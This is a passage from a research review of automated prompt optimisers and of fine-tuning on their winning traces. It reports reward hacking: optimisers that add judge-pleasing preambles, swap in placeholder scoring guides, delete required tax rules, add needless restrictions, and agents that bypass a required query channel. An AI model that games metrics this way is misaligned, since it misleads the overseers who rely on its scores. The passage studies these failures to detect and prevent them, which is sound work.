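|---|---|---|
| Selection tasks | 24 | 0.202 |
| Exact training questions | 24 | 0.090 |
| New questions on the training topics | 96 | 0.112 |
| Test tasks on new topics | 500 | 0.079 |

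The gain on the training questions was almost the same as the gain on new topics, but it should have been much larger if the key had worked. Both prompts answered 92% of the training questions correctly. On the new questions about training topics, the gain was smaller for the six topics whose answers appeared in the key (0.071) than for the other six (0.154). Lumer and colleagues concluded that the key contributed nothing to the gain, and that the gap between the selection and test gains came from choosing among several prompts with only 24 tasks and a noisy judge.

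A rough calculation suggests luck is a large part of the explanation. On the test set, the change in score between the two prompts had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks. That much variation would make the top scorer among seven equally good prompts, tested on 24 tasks, look about 0.06 too good on average. The actual gap between the selection and test gains was 0.123, about twice as large. That is a little above the range of underestimates Hu and Tang found for GEPA, and a single search can easily be luckier than average.

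The researchers also repeated the search twice with different random seeds and got test gains of 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement wasn't due to one lucky seed. The gap between the selection and test gains varied from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three searches, which they took as further evidence of luck. This is weaker evidence than the test of the key, because each search also produced a different prompt, and the prompts may contain different amounts of memorised material.

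### Feedback and the limits of the study

In the feedback experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers ran two searches with each version of the metric and tested all the resulting prompts on 120 new tasks with the original metric. Prompts from searches with separate feedback on each citation check gained an average of 0.075. Prompts from searches with only an overall score lost 0.021, even though their selection scores had risen by 0.040. Rounding the scores to three levels made little difference to the test gain, which was 0.079.

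Scoring every report three times produced a test gain of 0.059. The gap between selection and test gains was 0.049, no narrower than the 0.043 for single scoring. Repeated scoring averages out variation in the judge's scores, but the search still depends on the same 24 tasks. If most of the luck comes from which tasks are in the set, adding tasks should help more than scoring each report again. With two searches per version, though, differences this small could easily be chance.

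The test of the answer key was also small, with 24 questions run once each. The assistant already answered about 22 correctly with the original prompt, so the key could correct only about two answers. The result shows that this key added little for this assistant. A key could matter much more if the model couldn't find the answers by itself, and the researchers expect more pressure to memorise in narrow fields where the same names and facts keep coming up.

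They also tried removing the key from the winning prompt. On 100 test tasks, the original prompt scored 0.684, the winning prompt without the key 0.731, and the full winning prompt 0.767. The general rules seem to account for more than half of the gain, but neither increase was statistically significant by itself.

All these scores came from the same judges that guided the search, so testing on new topics can't by itself rule out that the gain came from overfitting to those judges. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, rescore 12 of the test tasks. The gain was larger with this judge, at 0.129 against 0.069. This is encouraging, but 12 tasks is a very small sample. The study also covers only one assistant and one collection of news articles.

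### When the judge overfits

Engineers can overfit a judge by tuning its prompt on too few examples. Wahi tuned a judge to rate code quality from 1 to 5 and compared its ratings with reference scores. The judge matched the reference score exactly for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but with the same prompt it matched only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

The full set of 54 directories appears to include the 15 used for tuning. If the judge matched 12 of those 15 and 28 of all 54, it matched 16 of the other 39. Its match rate on new code would then be 41%, compared with 52% on the full set.

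Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model tuned to agree with them scored the rest, so some of the disagreement could come from errors in the reference scores. The tuning set was also so small that each directory changed the result by almost seven points, and another passage in the paper gives its size as ten. Even so, a company that checked its judge only on the tuning examples would start a prompt search with far too much confidence in the metric.

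### What would reach the training data

Luck affects fine-tuning mainly by changing which prompt generates the traces. The prompt's inflated average doesn't carry over to the training data, because the trace filter scores each new output separately. If the contract reviewer's prompt passed 60% of the clauses used to select it but its true rate is 54%, running it on 2,000 new clauses would produce about 1,080 training examples instead of the expected 1,200. The engineers might also have missed a better prompt, but the inflated score wouldn't make the passing traces worse.

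The damage is greater when a bad rule gets into the prompt by luck. In the DeepSeek search on Wikipedia questions, SkillOpt accepted an edit that encouraged answers such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the expected answer was "8,211". The edit raised the selection score by only 0.8 points, which could easily have been luck, and the test score then fell by 6.2 points. A loose trace filter would have kept many of the longer answers, and a model trained on them could have learned to answer the same way.

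Memorised answers can appear in the traces. If engineers reuse the search examples to make training data, the model can copy an answer from its prompt, and the trace will pass because the answer is correct. Its reasoning might then refer to a list that later users won't supply, much as Shin's contract reviews referred to a hidden commentary. On new questions, the model might repeat a memorised fact where it doesn't belong, and a filter that checks only the final answer wouldn't catch it. Lumer and colleagues measured whether the answer key raised the score, but not how often its contents appeared in the assistant's reports. A key that doesn't raise the score during the search could therefore still leave errors in the training data.

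## Gains that come from exploiting the metric

A prompt can also score well by exploiting a flaw in the metric. APE's "No comment" answers counted as truthful but gave the reader no information. A metric exploit is behaviour that raises the score without improving the quality the metric is meant to measure. Exploits usually work on new inputs too, so retesting the prompt on fresh cases with the same metric won't expose them. The studies below examine the search for high-scoring prompts and outputs, but none fine-tuned a model on the outputs of an optimised prompt.

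### The proxy gap

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a mathematical companion to the field report on contract review, defines the proxy gap as

$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Here π is the system's behaviour, meaning the probability of each possible output for each input. Ĵ is the metric's expected score and J is the expected true quality, on the same scale. If the judge gives the contract reviewer's explanations an average of 0.80 and careful lawyers would give them 0.65, the gap is 0.15.

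The change in the gap from the seed prompt, g(π) − g(π₀), is better evidence that a prompt exploits the metric than the gap alone, which can exist without any exploitation. For example, a judge that adds 0.1 to every score has a gap of 0.1 with every prompt but still ranks the prompts correctly. Suppose the judge gave the seed prompt 0.60 and the lawyers would have given it 0.55. The optimised prompt then raised the metric by 0.20 but quality by only 0.10, so the gap grew by 0.10 and half of the apparent improvement was real.

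Both expected values cover every input the system might receive, so a lucky selection set doesn't affect them. Memorised answers hardly affect them either, because they help only with the few clauses they came from. An exploit does affect them, because it comes from a flaw in the judge. A judge that gives higher scores to answers that cite statutes will probably do the same on next year's contracts and on the clauses the engineers use to make training data.

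Nobody can measure true quality perfectly. Wahi recommends that researchers state what their independent evaluation (such as expert reviews or separately written tests) measures, and report quality separately from the metric. A gap of 0.15 between the two could accompany a large improvement or a decline in quality.

### How far a short edit can move a model

Wahi compares three ways to optimise a system against a metric: training the weights, generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-*n*), and rewriting the prompt. One mathematical limit applies to all three. It depends on how far the system's behaviour has moved from the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

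$$d(\pi,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

This is zero if every output *y* is as likely as before for every input *x*, and it grows as the system comes to favour outputs that used to be rare. The limit on the added gap is

$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d(\pi,\pi_0)}{2}}$$

where *M* is the distance between the judge's largest underestimate and its largest overestimate. The proxy gap is the judge's average error. Changing the system's behaviour can change that average only by moving probability from some outputs to others, and the change can't exceed *M* times the amount of probability moved. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that this amount is at most √(*d*/2).

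If *M* is 1 and *d* is 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 0.10. If *d* is 2, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

During training, engineers can keep *d* small by penalising it. For best-of-*n*, *d* is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.84 when the system picks from 16 outputs. Prompt optimisation has no comparable limit. Engineers can restrict the length of a prompt or the number of edits, but neither gives a useful bound on *d*.

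Suppose the seed prompt leads the contract reviewer to cite a statute in 5% of its explanations, and one added line raises this to 95%. That change alone makes *d* at least 2.65, which is too large for the limit to give any protection. The model receives this line with every clause, so it can change nearly every output.

Real edits have had large effects too. Agrawal and colleagues found this when they added irrelevant facts to a maths prompt. In Wahi's own system, software normally rejected any patch with more than two instruction edits or more than one new example. One patch passed those checks and a reviewing model approved it, but it cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. If this was the smallest suite, which had nine cases, the number passed fell from eight to three.

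### A worked example with five outputs

The size of the move still doesn't determine how much harm it does. Wahi illustrates this with a system that has five possible outputs and two imperfect judges.

| Output | Probability at the start | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
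| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates d and e, which are rare. Judge B overrates a, which is worthless and already makes up half of the outputs.

The example replaces a real prompt with a dial, *t*, that runs from −2 to 2. Each output has a fixed number *f* (−1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, for a to e). Setting the dial to *t* multiplies each output's probability by *e*^(*tf*), and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Positive settings favour the outputs near the bottom of the table, and negative settings favour a.

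With judge A, the score is highest at *t* = 2. The figure for output c becomes 0.16 × 7.39 = 1.18, and the five figures add up to 2.53, so c's new probability is 1.18 / 2.53, or about 47%. With judge B, the score is highest at *t* = −2, where output a's probability is 92%.

| | Optimising for judge A | Optimising for judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 0.30 to 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| True quality | 0.31 to 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.04 |
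| Added gap | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Distance moved, *d* | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| Largest added gap the limit allows | 0.78 | 0.44 |

An exploit that is already common takes very little optimisation to amplify. The system moved about a third as far with judge B as with judge A, but the gap grew by twice as much. Judge B's score rose by only 0.12, so someone watching the scores would have had little reason to worry while quality fell almost to zero.

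Best-of-*n* behaves differently with judge A. As the number of samples grows, true quality rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, because the system eventually finds output e almost every time. The dial can't concentrate on e alone, so it stops at 0.60. Its limited range helped with judge A but not with judge B. Wahi chose the numbers to make these points, and a dial is a crude substitute for a prompt, so the example shows what can happen, not how often.

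### A stricter definition

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a related failure, reward hacking, more narrowly. The metric must correlate with true quality on the system's original behaviour, and optimising the metric must make quality worse than it was at the start. This definition excludes metrics that were never related to the goal. They argue that people choose metrics with ordinary behaviour in mind. For example, average vehicle speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive normally.

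In Wahi's example, judge A's scores have a correlation of about 0.93 with true quality on the original outputs, yet optimising for them without limit leads to output e, which has a quality of 0.10. This is reward hacking by the stricter definition, and it shows that a judge can agree closely with experts on ordinary outputs and still be exploitable. Judge B's scores correlate negatively with quality, so Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't count judge B as a reasonable proxy.

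The broader definition is more useful for predicting what enters the training data, because a prompt can be a real improvement and still increase the share of exploits in that data. Suppose a trace filter used judge A with a threshold of 0.66, so that only c, d and e passed. The overrated outputs d and e would make up 20% of the kept traces before optimisation and 45% after it, even though average quality nearly doubled.

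### Which methods find exploits

If training the weights can reproduce every behaviour that a prompt can produce, then the worst possible gap under weight training is at least as large as under prompt optimisation. But this comparison gives little indication of which exploits a particular search will find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested which exploits a model finds in 32 simulated settings based on real regulations. They removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, rewarded the model for good outcomes under the old rules, and counted how many of the loopholes it rediscovered.

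Reinforcement learning found 61% of the loopholes. With the same number of generated strategies, best-of-*n* found 54%, and EvoPrompt, an evolutionary search in which a language model combines and alters candidates, found 53%. Repeatedly prompting the model with a growing list of loopholes to avoid found 43%. Training found the most, but methods that did not change the model's weights still found many.

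In one example about social-media engagement, reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting. Wahi warns against treating this ratio as a general measure of how much training worsens exploitation, because the size of a score depends on the setting. The experiment searched for strategies within each setting rather than for a reusable prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about optimisers such as GEPA.

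### Three failures in production

Wahi's field report gives more direct evidence from several months of running prompt optimisers on contracts, compliance rules and code quality. In three of the incidents it describes, the optimiser found faults in the judge, in the software around it, and in the labels.

One judge compared the system's explanation of a problem in a contract with a human reviewer's, and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. Nobody had told the optimiser about this preference, but it changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The preamble was at least visible in the prompt, and *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) found that GEPA usually wrote exploits of flawed rewards into its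 prompts in plain English.

Wahi attributes the whole gain to the vocabulary. That may be slightly too strong. The same kind of judge had also failed a correct explanation for leaving out a stock phrase, so some of the newly passing explanations may have deserved to pass all along. Precision in finding defects doesn't measure how good the explanations are, so to settle this, lawyers would have to grade the explanations from both prompts without the preamble.

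The percentages also need some caution. The suites with this kind of judge had at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13. No whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates seem to come from different numbers of cases.

The parser incident happened while an optimiser was tuning a judge of code quality to match a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge began to write free-form prose without ratings. The evaluation software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for every missing rating. The original judge's ratings had been too high, and a flat 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings on average. For instance, if the references for three pieces of code were 1, 2 and 4, ratings of 4, 4 and 5 would be off by 2.0 on average, but three 3s would be off by only 1.3. In the real search, the average error fell from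 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the placeholder prompt as the best. A person discovered the problem during an audit.

This prompt might well have passed a test on new code, because rating everything 3 works about as well on any collection with a similar spread of ratings. It would be useless as a metric for another prompt search, because it gives good and bad code the same rating.

In the label incident, a program that converted reviewers' comments into labels looked for specific text. If that text was missing, it labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The system correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked the report as a false alarm because it contradicted the label. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse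 at its job.

The judge worked as intended here, so a better one wouldn't have helped. New test cases might not have helped either if the same program had labelled them.

These incidents show that such failures happen in real work, but not how often. Wahi, the sole author, came across them while doing other work and didn't search for them systematically. They occurred in internal systems that other researchers can't inspect. All the models came from one family, each pass rate came from a single run, and most suites had fewer than 20 cases.

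### A controlled test with computer code

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) provides a cleaner demonstration, although its search selected programs instead of prompts. In one task, a program had to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch, so that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3. A language model wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two best became the starting point for the next round. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Gozel also ran hidden tests that did not affect the search.

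In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. In its written comment, the judge identified the faulty line, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score.

The judge had the same misunderstanding. When Gozel asked it to solve the task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a safer judge despite being a smaller and cheaper model. It solved the task in all three attempts, and when it served as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored well while failing the hidden tests.

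Gozel then had the Opus judge write its own solution first and compare each program with it. On the range-merging task, this eliminated the problem in both runs. On a task about reading durations, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of faulty high-scoring programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 as the search began to produce programs with the same mistake. The experiment covered only four tasks, and two of them showed no exploitation because the model wrote correct code from the start.

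### Prompt hacking in PrefPO

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tried to count exploits in the prompts themselves. Their optimiser, PrefPO, can work without labelled examples. A language model compares the outputs of two prompts against written criteria, then rewrites the prompt that lost. The researchers compared PrefPO with TextGrad, an earlier optimiser in which a model criticises an output and revises the prompt in response.

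The experiment used 148 writing requests with requirements that code can check, such as a maximum number of words. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts, and on a single attempt it met the requirements of 39.9% of them. The optimisers rewrote each request separately to make GPT-4o meet its requirements more reliably.

The researchers defined prompt hacking as making a pass more likely by adding restrictions that the criteria don't require. They showed one kind that changes a number, as when TextGrad turned "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65", and another that bans words or phrases the original request allowed. GPT-4.1 read each prompt with its criteria and decided whether it contained a hack, and the researchers took the majority of three votes. They instructed it to ignore restrictions on subject matter and to allow restrictions that followed logically from the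 criteria, such as banning the word "cat" when the response couldn't contain the letter c.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacks | Requests on which all 20 attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 0%, because of how the requests were chosen |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% |

TextGrad's extra restrictions seem to have helped very little, since its success rate was only about two points higher than PrefPO's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparing two outputs leads to more cautious edits than criticising one, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

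The flag rates depend entirely on GPT-4.1's judgements. The researchers had people rate the prompts' readability, but nobody checked the hacking verdicts. For most prompts all three votes agreed, which shows that GPT-4.1 was consistent but not that it was right. It also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had touched. One of these asked for startup ideas for developing regions and included an instruction to answer in English, which wasn't among the criteria. The researchers therefore put more weight on the differences between methods than on the rates.

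The differences in how often prompts were flagged may partly reflect prompt length. TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO. A single unnecessary restriction was enough to flag a prompt, and a longer prompt has more places for one to appear.

The definition also differs from the proxy gap because it is based on the wording of the prompt rather than the quality of the outputs. A response with 65 sentences satisfies a request for at least 50. The researchers argue that such restrictions make responses worse in ways the checks miss. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, so it is unclear how many of the flagged prompts were metric exploits.

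### Hard cases

This makes formatting rules hard to classify. Suppose the lawyers want explanations under 300 words and the optimiser sets a limit of 200. PrefPO's judge would probably flag the change. If the lawyers find the shorter explanations just as useful, the change is harmless and more explanations do meet the requirement. But if the tighter limit removes reasons the lawyers need, the pass rate rises while the explanations get worse. The prompt is the same in both cases, so engineers have to examine the outputs to tell which has happened.

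Longer answers can be partly an improvement and partly an exploit. Suppose a new prompt doubles the length of the explanations, raising the judge's average score by 0.20 and the lawyers' average by 0.05. The proxy gap has grown by 0.15, but this wouldn't be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition because the lawyers' scores still rose. Engineers could treat the useful new points and the padding as separate behaviours by cutting the padding from a sample of explanations and having both the judge and the lawyers score them again. If only the judge's score fell, the padding was the exploit. Rejecting the whole prompt would also discard the useful points.

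A rule can also produce right answers for the wrong reason. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that were supposed to get information through a designated query channel. Some of the prompts GEPA wrote for them explained how to predict the answer from visible features of the task, so the agents didn't need to use the channel. The answers hadn't leaked into the prompts, since GEPA's feedback didn't include the hidden label and the test episodes were separate from those used in the search.

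The prediction rules were a legitimate discovery if the designers only wanted correct decisions on tasks like these, but an exploit if they also needed the agents to check before acting, because the metric didn't measure checking.

A gain can also depend on a narrow range of inputs. A contract reviewer might learn to report a problem in every clause from one supplier because that supplier's template has a known error. The reports would be correct, and the proxy gap on current contracts could be zero, but the same rule would produce false alarms once the supplier fixed the template. Engineers who fine-tuned a model on the earlier reports would have trained it on correct answers that did not depend on the wording of the clause.

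## How winning traces become fine-tuning data

Engineers can undo a bad prompt by restoring the old one. Fine-tuning is harder to correct because they can't easily remove what the model learned from a few hundred bad traces without discarding the whole training run. The way the software selects and processes traces before training therefore matters a lot. In several studies, researchers fine-tuned models on an optimised prompt's outputs, mostly for tasks with known answers. They reported what the models gained or lost, but none of them counted the exploits in the training data.

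### BetterTogether and BootstrapFinetune

Soylu and colleagues' BetterTogether algorithm optimises the prompts, fine-tunes the weights on traces from those prompts, and then optimises the prompts again for the new weights. Engineers can leave out any of these three stages. A single pass is one prompt search followed by one round of fine-tuning.

For the fine-tuning, the researchers extended BootstrapFinetune, an existing DSPy tool. It would process the contract reviewer's traces as follows:

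1. Run the reviewer with the optimised prompt on every training clause, including the clauses used in the prompt search.
2. Keep a trace if the metric's score for the final explanation is at least λ, the threshold. When an answer can only be right or wrong, λ is 1.
3. Split each kept trace into separate examples, one for each call to the model. A clause that passes gives one example of picking out a phrase and one of writing an explanation.
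4. Replace the optimised prompt in each example with a plain one.
5. Combine the examples from all the modules and fine-tune one model on them.
6. Use the tuned model in every module of the reviewer.

Soylu and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. If *W* is a table of weights, LoRA replaces it with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

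where *B* and *A* are two thin tables and *r* is their width. With *r* set to 32, as in these experiments, a table with 4,096 rows and columns needs only about 262,000 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. The researchers corrected only two kinds of table, which help determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word, and went through the training data five times. They noted that a different fine-tuning method might have changed their results.

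### Wrong steps in a passing trace

The filter in step 2 checks only the final output, but step 3 turns every intermediate output into a training example. Soylu and colleagues published a sample run that shows the problem. Mistral 7B was asked to name the smallest North American deer subject to Foster's rule, the observation that animals on islands tend to become larger or smaller than their mainland relatives. The first module wrote that the rule estimates an animal's weight from the surface area of its ears, and searched for "ear surface area". The search still found an article about the Key deer. The last module wrote that Foster's rule refers to endangered deer in the Florida Keys, but still gave the correct answer, Key deer.

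This run used a plain prompt, but the filter would treat a run with an optimised prompt the same way. It would keep the trace and produce three training examples, two of which contain false statements about Foster's rule.

BootstrapFewShot can put the same kind of error into a prompt, but a person can read all of a prompt's demonstrations because there are only a handful, while a training set can hold thousands.

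### What DSPy's current code does

Since 2024, the metric in BootstrapFinetune has become optional, according to DSPy's source code. Without a metric, every trace becomes training data. DSPy's tutorial on bank customers' queries got its lower result of 51% this way. Judging by the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the traces, close to half of the 500 training examples probably had the wrong label.

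BootstrapFinetune has no threshold setting. BootstrapFewShot has one, but when engineers leave it unset, any nonzero score counts as a pass, according to DSPy's documentation. DSPy's guide to optimisers explains that BootstrapFinetune collects successful traces in the same way, so a judge that returns fractional scores could accept nearly every trace.

PAPILLON, a program that removes private details from a request before sending it to an outside model, has a metric of this kind. In DSPy's tutorial on the program, a judge estimates the answer's quality and the share of private details that leaked, and the code calculates

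$$\frac{\text{quality} + (1 - \text{leakage})}{2}$$

A useless answer that leaked nothing would score 0.5. If BootstrapFinetune counts every score above zero as a pass, that answer would enter the training data. Engineers can prevent this by writing a metric that returns only pass or fail.

Even that may not work if the metric needs the trace. In December 2025 a developer with the username CDBiddulph reported that BootstrapFinetune's trace-collection function recorded each trace but gave the metric an empty value instead. A metric that checked the contract reviewer's choice of phrase would have had nothing to check. SemanticF1 applies its threshold only when it receives a trace and otherwise returns the raw score, so an explanation that scored 0.2 could have passed. CDBiddulph proposed a fix, and engineers can check whether their version has this problem by printing what the metric receives.

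The settings show less clearly which prompt the training examples contain. Soylu and colleagues swapped in a plain prompt, but BootstrapFinetune has no option for this. The closest option, `exclude_demos`, is off by default, and its name suggests that the training examples normally include the prompt's demonstrations. Turning it on also removes the demonstrations from the finished program, but doesn't change the instructions. If GEPA had added an instruction to cite a statute to the contract reviewer's prompt, that instruction would still be there after training. In a code comment, the developers ask what the correct behaviour should be, so they don't seem to have settled the question. The safest check is to open the training file, which DSPy saves in a folder that engineers can choose.

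### Prompt removal as context distillation

Training a model to behave as if it had a prompt, without showing it the prompt, is called context distillation. Step 4 of the 2024 recipe is a simple version of it. The model produces outputs *y* for an input *x* with the optimised prompt *c* in place, and then trains on pairs of *x* and *y* alone. With enough data and capacity, it would learn to produce each output as often as it appears in the training set. Because the filter removes the failures, that frequency is

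$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid c,x)\,\mathbf{1}[\mu(y)\ge\lambda]}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid c,x)}$$

where π is the model with the prompt, μ is the metric, and the bold **1** equals 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails.

The model can therefore show a habit more often after tuning than it did with the optimised prompt. Suppose the prompt makes the contract reviewer cite a statute in half of its explanations, and the judge passes 90% of explanations with a citation and 30% of those without. Out of 100 explanations, 45 with citations and 15 without would pass. Citations would then appear in 75% of the training examples, and the model would learn to cite statutes more often than before.

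If the training examples kept the optimised prompt, a model trained on its own traces would mostly learn to favour outputs that pass the filter, because it already tends to produce those traces when given that prompt. With a plain prompt, it also has to learn the behaviour that the optimised prompt's instructions and demonstrations produced.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, argue that training on a fixed set of outputs has a weakness. The student model learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. In their method, the student writes an answer without the prompt. The teacher, which has the prompt, then estimates how likely each possible next word would be at every point in that answer, and training brings the student's estimates closer to the teacher's. The quantity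 to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the student, *y* is its answer, and the part of *y* before position *t* is what it has written so far. The divergence is the measure of distance Wahi used for prompt edits. No metric filters the answers, so in the statute example the target would be 50% citations instead of 75%.

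Ye and colleagues tested the method on medical questions and on identifying harmful content, using system prompts from the optimiser MetaSPO. On the medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B originally scored 59.4% without the prompt and 66.4% with it. Without the prompt, it scored 71.0% after ordinary context distillation and 76.3% after the new method. Across three models and both tasks, models trained by either method did better without the prompt than the original models did with it, and the new method scored higher than ordinary distillation in five of the six comparisons.

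These results are good evidence that training can transfer the benefits of an optimised prompt into a model's weights. They don't show whether exploits transfer as easily, because the researchers scored the answers against known labels and wanted the model to learn everything the prompt taught.

### When the prompt comes back

Engineers might fine-tune a model without its optimised prompt and then use the two together. In the pseudocode for BetterTogether, for example, the training examples contain a plain prompt, but the fine-tuned program keeps the optimised prompt from the first search.

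Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that a model trained to work without a prompt often does worse when the prompt is restored. They used Ye and colleagues' method on 14 pairings of model and task, then compared each trained model with and without the original prompt. In eight of the 14, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. The models had been trained to answer without the prompt, but nothing in the training limited how their answers with it could change.

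Their remedy adds a second training goal that penalises the model when its answers with the prompt drift from its answers without it. This made restoring the prompt less harmful in 12 of the 14 combinations. On average, the share of correct answers that the prompt turned into wrong ones fell by 7.2 percentage points.

The experiments had no trace filter, and some of the prompts were hints about a game or a maths problem rather than the product of an automated search. But the experiments are still a good reason for engineers to test a tuned model with both prompts before choosing one.

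### Results of a single pass

Soylu and colleagues' single-pass results were mixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test examples, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Fine-tuning only | Prompt search only | Search, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | Mistral 7B | 17.2 | 22.9 | 33.8 | 36.3 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 13.2 | 12.2 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
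| | Llama 3 8B | 31.6 | 34.8 | 46.9 | 42.8 |
| School maths | Mistral 7B | 40.3 | 40.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 24.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 72.7 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Iris species | Mistral 7B | 26.0 | 29.3 | 57.3 | 30.7 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | Too few traces | 56.7 | 26.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 48.0 | 37.3 | 79.3 | 44.0 |

Optimising the prompt before fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone in all eight pairings where the researchers could compare them, which supports the idea that a better prompt produces better training data. But compared with using the optimised prompt alone, adding fine-tuning improved results in only three pairings and worsened them in the other six.

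Accuracy fell by far the most on classifying iris species. Llama 3 8B scored 62%, 96% and 80% in three runs with optimised prompts, and 50%, 42% and 40% after fine-tuning. The test set had only 50 flowers, but drops this large in all three runs are unlikely to be chance.

Too little data may be part of the reason. There were 50 training flowers, so if the optimised prompt got about 80% of them right, the model had around 40 traces to learn from. Five passes through 40 traces, eight at a time, adjust the weights only 25 times. The optimised prompt could show the model up to three flowers with their measurements and species, and 25 small adjustments may not have been enough to replace that information. If the test program still had the optimised prompt, as the pseudocode implies, the training may instead have made the model worse at using it, much as Wang and colleagues found. An exploit is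 an unlikely explanation, because the metric compared each answer with the true species.

The current version of DSPy's BetterTogether offers some protection against losses like these. According to its documentation, it scores the program on a validation set after every stage and returns the best version, even if that version came before fine-tuning. If engineers don't provide a validation set, it reserves 10% of the training examples for this. However, validation uses the same metric as the search, so a version that had become better at exploiting the metric would also score higher in validation.

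The page also includes a more encouraging result from Databricks, a data and AI company, which tested GPT-4.1 on extracting information from long business documents. Fine-tuning alone raised the score by 1.9 points, GEPA alone by 2.1, and the two together by 4.8.

### Reinforcement learning with the prompt left in place

Ziems and colleagues left the optimised prompt in place during training. Their method extends Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. It works like this for a program with several modules:

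1. Run the program 12 times on the same input, with the optimised prompt.
2. Score each final output with the metric.
3. Give every module call in a run the score of that run's final output.
4. Put matching calls in a group, such as the second search query from each of the 12 runs.
5. Make the outputs with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how far a run's score is from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose 8 of the contract reviewer's 12 explanations cite a statute and pass, and the other 4 don't and fail. The average score is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each citing explanation gets +0.71 and each of the others gets −1.41. GRPO makes the four failures less likely, even if they were the better explanations, whereas supervised fine-tuning would just leave them out.

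Comparing attempts can help with intermediate errors, though. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on any false step in a trace that happened to score well, whereas GRPO tends to discourage a step if runs containing it usually score worse. In one example from Ziems and colleagues, the program had to find articles related to a claim that mentioned a sports field named after the American football player Eli Manning. Before training, one module recorded the field's name as a fact, although none of the retrieved articles mentioned it. After training, the module noted that the search results didn't mention the field, so the next module could look for it.

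The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over three runs. For the bank queries and the search for evidence, the metric compared the program's output with known answers. For the private requests, which used PAPILLON, a language model judged the results.

| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Prompt search only | Reinforcement learning only | Search, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
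| Bank queries | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| Private requests | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Evidence for claims | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |

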